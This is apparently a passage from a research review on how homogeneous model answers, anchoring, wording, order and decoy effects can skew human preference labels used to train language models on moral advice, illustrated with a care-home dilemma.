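Productivity tips and wedding toasts are very different from the care-home promise. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and readers judge whether they were in the wrong. A model rewrote the posts to hide their origin, and the final set had 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts. Ten models then gave as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had, with reasons.

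The models agreed with readers when almost all readers agreed, but when readers were split nearly evenly, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. Even the best models frequently settled on one verdict, usually that the behavior was acceptable. If people split 50–50 and a model says "acceptable" 84% of the time, two random readers would disagree half of the time, but two answers from the model would disagree only 27% of the time. So the option sets are least varied, relative to human opinion, on the questions where people disagree most.

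The models' reasons were even narrower. The ten values that models cited most often made up 81.6% of their value mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Some of this gap is expected, because thousands of people wrote the human comments and ten models wrote the rest. Reddit readers also aren't a representative sample of the public, and they judged the original posts, while the models judged rewritten ones. Still, a rater who cares about a value other than autonomy would probably often find no answer that argues from that value.

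*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found a lean that bears more directly on Ruth's case. Three models chose between two courses of action in each of 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit advice forums. GPT-4o had labelled the main value behind each option, and the researchers sorted these labels into four groups. All three models consistently favored exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. Models might lean the same way for a daughter torn between her own life and a promise to her mother, although her case also involves health and safety, which belong to another group. Each model made a single forced choice at temperature zero, so the result shows the direction of its default stance but not how rarely it would depart from it. The study compared the models with each other, not with how people would choose.

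Forced choices may also be a poor guide to the paragraphs of advice that raters read. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) inferred the values of five small open models from short answers and from long ones, in which the models put their most important arguments first. The two sets of values correlated only weakly, which is a reason for caution about Chen and colleagues' result and about any claim that models hold one stable set of values. But when Nair and Wang drew ten long answers to the same dilemma, models with alignment training ordered their values more consistently than models without it. Training seems to make repeated answers more alike, so sampling again is a less promising way to get varied options.

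The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar results from older research on the Moral Machine, a study that collected people's choices in dilemmas about self-driving cars. Models had almost deterministic preferences where people's were graded, and the models' judgments changed with the language of the prompt and with cues about persona.

### How alike different models are

Mixing models may not give a developer much variety, even if each model has its own default stance. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each write 50 answers to 100 open-ended requests. They measured similarity with embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. Two models from the same company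 wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers show much less than they seem to. Jiang and colleagues compared them only with the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, about 0.11, which any two sensible answers to the same request would exceed. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs passed the 0.8 mark that Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. It is unclear how much of it is peculiar to models, because neither team had a usable sample of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried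 to collect one but suspected that models had written most of the submissions.

The objection seems right, especially for moral advice. An answer that tells the daughter to keep her promise and one that releases her share a topic, a tone and most of their vocabulary, so embeddings would probably rate them as very similar. Counting stances is more informative than measuring the distance between embeddings. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted what 15 models compared time to in a metaphor, 80.5% of answers used a river, followed by a long tail of rarer images. Among answers that committed to one metaphor, the share was 85.1%, so four of them drawn at random would all be about rivers 52% of the time. The alternatives exist, but an ordinary option set often misses them, as with the 4% stance.

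When a model has a long tail of rare answers, a prompt can draw them out. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings, such as asking the model to write as a poet or to avoid what most models would say. All five raised the variety measured by embeddings. Under the strongest ones, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could easily be due to chance. A developer who judges a widened set by its embedding scores could therefore overestimate how many new positions it contains.

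At least one study finds that models differ on moral questions. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave many models a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds. The models relied on different foundations from one another and from a nationally representative sample of people, and the differences grew with the models' capabilities. This may be compatible with the narrower findings, since models can rate moral concerns differently on a questionnaire and still give a worn-out carer the same advice. Mixing models does seem to help a little. When Russo and colleagues pooled ten models into a panel, the average gap from human verdicts was 22 points, against 25 for the best single models. The PRISM experiment suggests that mixing models helps less than asking one model for different answers.

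### Who chooses the stances, and whether a model can voice them

The one-line prompt leaves the model to decide what counts as a different answer, so the training that narrowed its default answers may also have narrowed the alternatives it produces. Researchers can instead name the dimensions along which answers should differ, as Zhang and colleagues did for their survey, but then the set covers only the dimensions they thought of. The traditional axis would probably capture Ruth's view of promises to a parent, though it has no obvious place for the compromise of trying respite care first.

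Another method is to start from what people have written. *CommunityBench* (2026), a benchmark for matching models to online communities, builds its option sets from Reddit comments. It mixes popular and unpopular comments and different emotional tones, and it rejects any comment whose similarity to one already in the set reaches 0.8. Two comments can still differ in popularity and tone but give the same advice. Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest that the similarity cut-off might also discard real disagreements that use the same words, although the group used a different embedding model.

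For moral questions, a better rule would be to ask a sample of people what they would advise and include every stance that more than, say, 5% of them take. Someone still has to set the threshold and decide when two pieces of advice count as one stance. In the first of Coyne's roles, where raters only extend the designers' judgments, the designers can reasonably make these choices. But if the labels are supposed to represent the public, a developer who picks the stances has already shaped the result. Zhang and colleagues say they don't recommend steering models toward every preference. It can be worth offering raters a stance to learn how many people hold it, even if a model shouldn't adopt it.

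A set with four distinct stances would also mostly avoid the vote-splitting that Xu and colleagues described. In the first turn of each Community Alignment conversation, however, three answers come from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth is the model's default, so the default stance can easily appear twice.

The harder problem is getting a model to express a view it rarely takes in the way that people who hold it would, and there are some signs that models can't do this unaided. Russo and colleagues told models to answer as a Reddit user of a particular age and gender, or with an inferred political leaning. These personas matched human verdicts slightly less well than plain GPT models did. A different prompt, which gave the model values that people had cited in their own comments on similar dilemmas, improved the match with human judgments by 64.3% and the variety of values by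 13.1%. Models could apparently argue from less common values when people supplied them.

Models adjust their moral language to the user. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on "moral mimicry", in which a model's justifications changed with the user's apparent identity. So a daughter who mentions her church might get a more traditional answer than one who doesn't. But fitting an argument to an identity can easily produce a caricature. The instructions for the Community Alignment answers told the model not to open with phrases like "As a X" or "From Y perspective", presumably because it tended to announce the viewpoint it was imitating. The instructions for GPT-4o as a judge linked survival values to an ethnocentric outlook and low trust and tolerance. Few people who care most about economic security would describe themselves that way, and an answer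 written to fit the description might not appeal to them.

An easy test is to ask people who hold a view whether they would endorse the model's version of it. In the care-home case, a model asked for diverse values might write that the daughter should keep her promise if she can, but remember that her own health comes first. Ruth might well prefer the warm answer that releases the daughter outright. The label would then record that she saw a promise-keeping answer and rejected it, which would mislead the developer more than a set of answers that left her view out.

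## Evidence that raters move toward what a model shows them

Ruth could judge a hundred option sets that omit her view and still believe that the daughter should keep her promise. Anchoring would change that belief, or at least what she says when asked. The most direct evidence of anchoring comes from a related task, in which people sort passages of text into categories while seeing a model's suggested categories.

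### Annotators who saw a model's suggestions

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) describe an experiment with 410 people recruited online. Most of them labelled quotes from group conversations about vaccines and COVID-19 in New York. Community workers had drawn up 20 labels for the quotes, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" and "Not wanting to get the virus". Each annotator read about 20 quotes and marked every label that applied. Five annotators read each quote, and a label normally counted if at least three chose it.

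Some annotators worked unaided. Others saw the labels GPT-4 had picked for the quote, shown in one of three ways: a line of text beginning "Suggested tags", the same line with the words "from AI" added, or answers already highlighted in the form. Annotators did not have to accept the suggestions. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also gave, under looser and stricter rules for counting a label.

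| Annotators who had to choose the label | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions (three forms) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Mentioning AI made little difference, since the results for all three forms were within six points of one another under majority voting. Full agreement was highest, at 38%, with the form that highlighted the answers in advance. When Llama 3.1, an open model, made the suggestions, annotators followed 65% of them by majority vote.

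These figures overstate how far individual annotators moved, because a majority vote can turn a moderate shift among individuals into a large shift in the result. The table still puts limits on the individual rate, which is the average number of annotators who chose a label, divided by five. That average equals the sum of the shares of labels chosen by at least one, two, three, four and five annotators. The table has the last three shares, and the first two must lie between the majority figure and 100%. So the average unaided annotator chose between 30% and 54% of GPT-4's labels, and the average annotator with suggestions chose between 65% and 78%. That is a rise of at least 11 points and possibly more than 40. Even 11 points is a sizeable effect for a list of tags that people could ignore.

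The shift changed the speakers' apparent motives. Unaided annotators applied "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotes, making it the rarest of the personal motives for getting vaccinated. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text applied it to 19, which tied it for second most common. This change is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that models lean toward secular-rational values, although a single label could easily move in that direction by chance.

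Showing annotators the suggestions also raised the model's measured performance. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels against both sets of human labels using F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds, and equals 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unaided annotators and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions, although its labels were the same both times. Llama's score rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79. The two models agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with unaided annotators, so replacing one model's suggestions with another's would probably push annotators in a similar direction.

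Agreement checks would not catch the suggestions' influence, because all five annotators saw the same ones and so agreed with one another more often. Keeping only unanimous judgments would favor those that a suggestion had influenced.

The suggestions may have improved the annotations. With 20 possible labels per quote, unaided annotators probably missed some that applied, and a suggestion could remind them, much as a closed list of answers can remind survey respondents of one they wouldn't have thought of. Annotators with suggestions said they understood the task better. They didn't work faster, and they failed the built-in comprehension checks about as often as the other annotators, so they don't seem to have stopped reading. But Schroeder and colleagues treated the unaided majority as the truth, and for subjective labels like these it is hard to prove either group right.

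### Wrong suggestions, and experts

When a task has known answers, researchers can tell helpful suggestions from harmful ones. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." The researchers wrote the claims themselves and planted errors in some.

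Participants caught 82% of misprinted numbers and about 77% of errors that took a real number from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Every participant saw suggestions, so we don't know how many would have got the hard tables wrong unaided. The pattern is still worrying for moral questions, where there is no misprint to find and the judgment depends on how the rater understands the issue.

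About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who liked AI and automation accepted more wrong claims. Sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct claims. The participants who hadn't taken the survey, who are probably closer to an ordinary labelling workforce, behaved like the people who liked AI. Attitudes weren't assigned at random, so something else about the sceptics might explain their accuracy. If the result carries over, a company that recruits raters who enjoy working with chatbots will get raters who defer to them more.

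Paying for accuracy had no clear effect. Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus on top of the £1.95 for the task if they finished in the top 10%. That is a weak incentive, since nine in ten would get nothing, but Tversky and Kahneman's payments for accuracy didn't reduce anchoring either. On the care-home prompt, a bonus would have the same problem as a gold label.

Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to type in the right value whenever they rejected a claim. These participants rejected fewer claims, both correct and incorrect. A pairwise comparison doesn't have this problem because choosing either answer takes one click. But if a developer added a "both are bad" button that opened a text box, raters would probably report fewer objections than they had.

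The evidence on whether experts resist a model's suggestions better than crowdworkers do is older and very thin. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four policy experts assign topics to interview transcripts about AI policy in India, once with GPT-4's suggestions and once without. With suggestions, average agreement with the model, corrected for chance, rose from 43.9% to 71.5%, and the experts worked more than twice as fast. One expert's agreement rose by 3 points and another's by 55. Each expert read different transcripts with and without help, so some of that variation must come from the texts. The paper reports an extremely small p-value, but it treats 176 paragraphs as the sample when only four people made the judgments.

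An earlier stage of the same study, in which the experts decided which topics the interviews covered, is more interesting for moral questions. The two who received GPT-4's list of 22 topics mostly merged or deleted its entries and ended up with 12. The two who started without a list ended up with 27. All four then met and agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which GPT-4's list didn't cover at all. One of the five was policing and surveillance, which the experts defended strongly even though it took up little of the transcripts. So the experts who hadn't seen the model's list supplied the topics it lacked, and the discussion persuaded the other two to include them.

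### From a suggested label to rival answers

There are two reasons to expect less anchoring in comparisons than Schroeder and colleagues found with suggested labels. A suggested label is a recommendation, whereas neither answer in a pair is marked as correct. Also, if the two answers disagree, the rater reads a case for each side, and the two influences may partly cancel.

Other features of the task favor a stronger effect. The answers contain reasons, unlike a bare tag. When both answers take the same stance, as is common on moral prompts, the rater in effect receives the same recommendation twice and no argument against it. Raters also do this for hours, over many prompts where the model leans the same way.

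Anchored raters also differ from anchored annotators in a way that matters for training, because an annotator's label changes immediately while a rater's may stay the same. Ruth valued the warm answer (A) at 1, the dry answer (B) at 0.5 and the promise-keeping answer at 3. Suppose that an afternoon of reading advice to put one's own health first raises her values for A and B by 0.5 each and lowers her value for the promise-keeping answer by 0.5. The gap between A and B is still 0.5, so she picks A 62% of the time, as before. The change appears only when a pair includes the promise-keeping answer, which she would now choose over A 73% of the time instead of 88%.

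On this account, anchoring has no visible effect on most labels but distorts the few that could have corrected the model. If 4% of answers take Ruth's side, about 8% of pairs contain such an answer, and those pairs provide nearly all the information about how many raters agree with her. A drop from 88% to 73% would make her support for the promise look weaker than it was when she started work.

This depends on the influence lasting from one prompt to the next. Beck and colleagues found a result that might count against this. Half of their participants first saw three wrong claims and half saw three right ones, and this made no clear difference to how they handled the remaining seven claims. But that experiment measured trust in a source of claims, and a rater's view of promises can slowly change even while she judges every answer afresh.

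### Swapped choices and unstable ratings

Two studies that use real or realistic preference data show that raters do not hold their judgments firmly. Results like these do not show that models influence raters, though people sometimes cite them as evidence that they do.

In Wu's experiment, described earlier, participants objected to only 9% of the secret swaps. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, an early public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic, so the texts resembled those in real labelling work.

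The 91% of swaps that went unnoticed is partly due to strict counting. A swap counted as noticed only if the participant wrote that the answer on the screen was not the one they had picked. Complaining that the answer was bad didn't count. In the final questionnaire, nine people who had not objected to any of their swaps described the manipulation. Some participants also wrote justifications that fitted their original choice better than the text in front of them. Wu estimates that 40% of participants showed some form of awareness.

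Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, about as often as two raters would agree if each independently picked the more popular answer about two thirds of the time. Many of the pairs must have been close calls, and it isn't surprising that people fail to notice when a choice they barely cared about is reversed.

Both answers in each pair came from a model, so a swap could only move participants from one model answer to another, not toward the model. Wu's result shows that participants were weakly attached to their choices, which would make anchoring easier if something else pushed them in a consistent direction. Wu cites research that comes closer. When experimenters secretly reversed people's choices between faces, the reversed preference carried over into later choices, and reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended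 to vote. A similar process could affect raters without any deception. Ruth picks the answer that releases the daughter because it is kind, and may then start to think of it as what she believes. Nobody seems to have tested this with raters.

Ghafouri and colleagues found a lean in one direction. Besides PRISM, they examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful a user's request is from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings of them differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. One person rated a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls at 100, and a request for a plan that would do much the same thing at 0.

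The more inconsistent half of raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the others. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. A developer who drops inconsistent raters to clean a dataset may therefore change its moral content without intending to.

The PluriHarms raters were judging requests rather than a model's answers, so this lean is not toward a model. Part of it may also come from the scale. Most of the requests quoted in the paper are alarming, and someone who rates everything near 100 has less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological measures explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't easily screen for it in advance.

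### The experiment that is missing

A direct test would randomly assign raters to compare either model-written or human-written answers, then ask for their own view of the question. No published experiment appears to have done this. Old preference data can't easily replace such a test because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, it usually lacks any record of what each rater had read before. A developer who kept that record could check whether raters choose promise-keeping answers less often late in a session than early on, although tiredness would complicate the comparison.

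The closest studies varied what a model showed people and then measured their opinions, but in tasks other than preference comparisons. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), participants wrote about social media with suggestions from a model that was either for or against it. Afterwards, those who had used the critical model were more likely to say that social media was bad for society. The difference was small (0.19 standard deviations), but participants had completed only one short writing task. Writing with suggestions could influence people more than judging responses does, since writers who accept a suggestion present it as their own view.

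More recently, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reported that talking with language models temporarily shifts people's value priorities toward personal concerns. A shift in that direction would worry Ruth, but having a conversation is a different task from comparing options.

Tessler et al. (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the Habermas Machine, a system that helps small groups discuss social and political questions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the procedure. Participants write their opinions, the model drafts several statements that might express the group's shared view, and participants rank the drafts. They then write criticisms, and the model revises. Participants preferred the model's statements to ones that human mediators wrote, and groups were less divided afterwards. Simply sharing opinions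 did not reduce division.

People's views moved after they read the Habermas Machine's drafts, which looks like evidence of anchoring. But the model built those drafts from the participants' own opinions, and *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI tools for public deliberation, notes that positions tended to shift toward the majority view. The drafts may therefore have changed people's views by showing them what other participants thought in a form they found acceptable. The comparison with human mediators measured which statements people preferred, so it doesn't show whether a human mediator's drafts would have moved opinions as much.

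The missing experiment would be inexpensive. If reading model answers moved raters by 0.19 standard deviations, as in the writing study, a researcher would need about 435 raters in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Choosing the comparison group is harder, because answers written by people would differ from the model's in stance, length and polish as well as authorship. To isolate the effect of stance, a researcher would have to match the answers on everything else, or have the model write all of them and vary only the position they take. The second design is easier to run and more relevant to training, because it would show how far raters follow the model's default stance.

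The size of the effect in preference comparisons is a guess until someone runs an experiment to measure it. Raters probably move toward the options they see, since people moved in the studies of labelling, writing and discussion. The shift per prompt is probably closer to the one in the writing study than to the one Schroeder and colleagues found, because no answer in a comparison is marked as recommended. A small shift could still matter if it builds up over weeks of work, but no study here followed anyone for that long.

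### When the influence is small or harmless

Raters can check much of what they judge, such as whether code runs or a date is right, which leaves little room for anchoring. The participants in *Bias in the Loop* caught most errors of that kind. There is also less room for anchoring when people already read a text as the model does. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's score for spotting talk about life after the pandemic was 0.81 whether or not people saw its suggestions. Its score for spotting health education by community organizations rose from 0.20 without suggestions to 0.76 with them. A score of 0.81 can't rise very far, but suggestions seem to have had the most influence where the model and unaided people understood a category differently. They probably also differ on contested moral questions.

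Suggestions can also be right. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of inferring facts about speakers from what they say, annotators missed that an Italian remark meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" was a sign that the speaker was vegetarian, and a model caught it. A model answer could similarly help Ruth by pointing out that a carer who collapses can't look after anyone, which is true and which she may not have considered. If she then gives the promise a little less weight, it is hard to call that a distortion.

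But she would give the same label if she had simply become used to hearing that people should put themselves first. One way to tell persuasion from familiarity is to ask her again after a week. If she still holds the new view and can give the reason that changed her mind, the model persuaded her, and a developer could defend using her later choices. If her view has drifted back, as the temporary shifts in *Deflecting the Value Compass* suggest it might, the labels she gave that afternoon recorded an opinion she held only while at work.

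## How wording and the other options sway moral judgments

Asking Ruth for her view again after a week would show whether it had lasted, but not what had influenced it. Moral psychologists test influences in a more controlled way. They give comparable groups the same dilemma, vary something that should make no difference, such as the wording, the order or an option that nobody wants, and see whether the judgments change. Their dilemmas mostly involve epidemics and runaway trains rather than advice to a tired carer, but wording, order and the available options also vary on a rater's screen.

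### Wording

In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described the same moral choice either by its good outcomes, such as lives saved, or by its bad ones, such as lives lost. In the experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the groups' judgments differed by half a standard deviation on average (d = 0.50). On a question that splits people evenly, a difference that size would mean about 61% support under one wording and 39% under the other.

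The true framing effect is probably smaller. Small studies that found small effects were suspiciously rare, and many results fell just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance, so unimpressive results probably went unpublished. Correcting for this reduced the effect to 0.22, or about 55% support against 45%, but did not eliminate it. The correction is crude, since it adds imaginary studies (93 here) until the results look symmetrical, but some correction is clearly needed. *Does incidental disgust amplify moral judgment?*, a meta-analysis of experiments that made people feel disgusted before or during a moral judgment, reports a small effect (0.11) that disappeared after correction for publication bias.

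Of the 243 effects that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario, 207 came from Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem or a modified version of it. Only 25 came from scenarios with no lives at stake, which are the closest to the care-home question. Those 25 averaged 0.43 before any correction and the rest averaged 0.51, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

People who respond to the wording aren't necessarily making a mistake. Someone might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the safe programme more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, doubt that this explains much, because experts who know the problem presumably know that the numbers are exact, but the wording affected them just as strongly. Among people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 79% chose the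 gamble when the options described deaths and 32% when they described people saved. The figures for people with graduate degrees in other subjects were 83% and 43%.

Philosophers may do better on simpler changes of wording. In a scenario from Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a man can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise that diverts it toward a fisherman. Some participants rated the claim that he should make the noise, "which will result in" the swimmers being saved, while others rated a version that instead mentioned the fisherman being killed. Ratings of the two versions differed significantly among laypeople but not among moral philosophers. The philosophers' apparent advantage is uncertain, though, because the study tested five effects without correcting for the number of tests, and the overall difference between the two groups was not significant.

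On the care-home prompt, a model that releases the daughter from her obligation will probably write about "arranging round-the-clock professional care" rather than "moving your mother into a home". If both answers do so, the rater never sees the other description. If the answers disagree, each describes the facts in its own way, so the rater's vote partly reflects the wording. A developer could measure the effect of wording by writing each answer with both descriptions. An effect of about 0.22 would shift a close vote by around ten points.

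### Which answer comes first

In the same study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants to rate actions in runaway-train dilemmas from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In the Switch case, a person diverts a boxcar from five people onto a sidetrack, where it kills one. In the Push case, the person saves the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path. People who read Switch first rated the diversion 3.2 on average, on the good side of neutral. People who had just rated Push or a similar case rated it 4.2, slightly on the bad side, a fairly large effect (d = 0.62). Ratings of Push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second.

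Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, argue that earlier research shows the same asymmetry. They say order only affects judgments of actions that people normally accept, and only when an action that people reject comes immediately before. The small change in the Push ratings suggests that this rule is too strict, but the asymmetry seems real. In the care-home case, this might mean that reading harsh-sounding advice first makes mild advice look worse, while the harsh advice looks about as bad in either position.

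Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of their participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent about twice as long on the train cases, but order and wording affected them as much as they affected the others. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these dilemmas or said they already had a stable opinion. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally bad when Switch came first, and 56% did so when it came second. Telling raters to reflect carefully would therefore probably not remove order effects.

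It is less clear whether order changes people's general principles. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, an earlier study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect when the cases came in one order and 46% when they came in the other. The doctrine treats killing someone as a means as worse than killing someone as a side effect. The 2015 study found 59% and 62%. Ruth might still say that promises to parents matter a great deal but judge this particular promise differently after an afternoon's work, so a researcher looking for anchoring should ask about the case as well as the principle.

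A rater usually reads both answers before choosing, whereas these participants rated one case before they saw the next. Order within a pair may therefore matter less, and developers can remove most of its effect by randomizing which answer comes first. Suppose coming first adds 0.5 to an answer's value for Ruth. She would then pick the warm answer over the dry one 73% of the time when it came first and 50% when it came second. The average is 62%, the same as with no order effect. But with only three raters per pair, one answer can easily come first more often by chance.

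### What a third answer does

Besides splitting votes, as Xu and colleagues described, a third option can change how people judge the other two. The philosopher Peter Unger predicted that people who refuse to sacrifice one person for several would change their minds if the dilemma offered more ways to intervene. *When killing the heavy man seems right* (Wiegmann and Meyer, 2015) tested this in three online experiments. The first used Unger's text and found no clear effect, probably because 83% of participants already chose the sacrifice with only two options.

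Their second experiment used a different story, in which a train is heading toward nine workers and a man named Carl can stop it by pushing a heavy worker off a bridge. When the only alternative was doing nothing, 56% chose to push. In another version, Carl could also intervene in four other ways, which would kill two, three, four or five people. Among participants who chose either pushing or doing nothing, 75% now chose pushing. Wiegmann and Meyer took this as support for Unger, but people who objected to pushing may instead have chosen one of the new ways to save the workers. The share of all participants who chose to push fell slightly, to 52%, while the share who chose to do nothing fell from 44% to 17%.

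Their third experiment is harder to explain this way. When participants considered pushing as the only way to save the workers, 29% said that Carl should do it. When a comparable group saw all six options, 71% chose pushing, even though they had more alternatives. Each group then switched to the other version. Of those who had already seen six options, 74% approved of pushing when it was the only proposal, 45 points more than in the group that had not seen the other options first.

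In *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020) later repeated the test with moral philosophers as well as laypeople. The additional options again raised ratings for pushing, and the philosophers were no less susceptible than the laypeople.

In these experiments, some people chose the additional options. Psychologists can isolate the influence of context more cleanly with a decoy, an option plainly worse than one of the others, which nobody has a reason to pick. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, asked 51 students to choose between rescue plans after a hurricane. The first plan had a 40% chance of saving 25 people, and the second had a 30% chance of saving 33. The third plan was a decoy. In one version it had a 40% chance of saving 22, which made it worse than the first plan. In the other it had a 25% chance of saving 33, which made it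 worse than the second. Each student saw ten pairs of questions like this.

Most students chose the same plan both times, but 84% of the switches were toward whichever plan had the inferior copy, or decoy, beside it. Such switches occurred in between a tenth and a fifth of pairs, so moving the decoy changed each plan's share of choices by roughly ten points. Decoys that were worse than both plans had no such effect. Hao and Lewis also found reversals in dilemmas without clear numbers, such as which prisoner to release given the crime's motive and the victim's age. The size of the effect varied between dilemmas, partly because people disagreed about which features were worse, so some people may have seen a decoy as a reasonable option.

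On the care-home prompt, this effect and vote-splitting have opposite effects on the result. Suppose raters see the warm answer that releases the daughter, an equally good answer that keeps the promise, and a second answer that releases her. If the second releasing answer is as good as the first, they split the votes for releasing her, and the promise-keeping answer gains. If it is a clumsy copy that no one chooses, it may make the warm answer look better by comparison, so Ruth's view loses votes. The developer can estimate which is happening from the additional answer's share of the votes.

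Pairwise comparison avoids both effects within a screen, but Wiegmann and Meyer's third experiment suggests that options from an earlier screen can affect the next judgment. Participants who saw the pushing proposal first were also less likely to choose pushing among six options later. Randomizing positions doesn't remove this influence when most of the earlier answers take the same stance. Varying the order of whole prompts between raters and checking whether the labels change would be more useful.

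### One answer alone or beside another

People can also judge an answer differently when they rate it alone than when they choose between answers. Hao and Lewis cite Barak-Corren, Tsay, Cushman and Bazerman (2018), among others, for the finding that preferences in trolley and medical dilemmas can become inconsistent when people switch between judging options separately, judging them together and making a forced choice. Wiegmann and Meyer's results seem to include an example. When they listed pushing and doing nothing and asked which Carl should choose, 56% picked pushing. When they described pushing as the only way to save the workers and asked whether Carl should do it, 29% said yes. They had changed the question because they suspected that the forced choice had raised the first figure. The two experiments used different people at different times, so the change in format might not account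 for the whole gap.

An answer that tells the daughter to keep her promise and hire help might look loyal and practical on its own, but careless beside one that explains how caring can damage a carer's health, because it doesn't mention the daughter's health. A rater could reasonably give it a thumbs up alone and reject it in the pair. The second judgment may be the better one, because the rater has learned something from the comparison about what a good answer should cover. But the other answer's warmth is also more noticeable in a pair, and that has nothing to do with whether the daughter should keep her promise.

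Developers who train on ratings of single answers could therefore end up with models that give different moral advice from those trained on comparisons, even if the raters are the same. Neither format measures a true preference that the other misses. Developers who want to learn what raters think about a contested question could benefit from collecting both ratings and comparisons on a sample of prompts and looking for stances that win in one format and lose in the other.

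### Advice with and without reasons

Chatbot answers also recommend something, so raters may be following advice. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested how much the influence of such advice depends on the reasons it gives. They asked people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Participants first read advice written by ChatGPT, either for or against pushing. Half read the full text and half read only the recommendation, without the supporting argument. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a "moral advisor". The table gives the share who judged it right to push, among the 1,269 who correctly recalled the advice and its source.

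| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, recommendation only | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, recommendation only | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice changed the result by 43 to 59 points, and none of the differences between the four rows was statistically significant. Participants found advice more plausible with an argument than without one (3.95 against 3.29 for ChatGPT's advice, on a scale from 0 to 6), but they did not follow it more often. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people accept advice because it relieves them of a hard choice, and then justify having accepted it. They note that participants who followed advice found the same text more plausible when they thought ChatGPT, rather than a moral advisor, had written it, although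 they gave ChatGPT less moral authority.

Krügel and colleagues' experiment had no group without advice, so we can't tell how far each recommendation moved people from the judgments they would otherwise have made. That baseline could be almost anywhere, given how much it varied between Wiegmann and Meyer's experiments. Participants saw a single recommendation rather than two answers that might disagree. The model was ChatGPT in its first weeks (December 2022), and Krügel and colleagues say that later versions recognize the dilemma and decline to take a side. The model's age matters less than it normally would, because a bare recommendation was enough to sway people, and a newer model can produce one just as easily.

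The arguments may also have been unnecessary in the trolley problem. It is obvious that five is more than one and that pushing someone to his death is terrible, so participants told only what to do could supply the reasons themselves. The care-home question has less obvious considerations, such as whether the mother might agree to release her daughter from the promise, so reasons could make more difference there.

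### Brief exposure and deliberate persuasion

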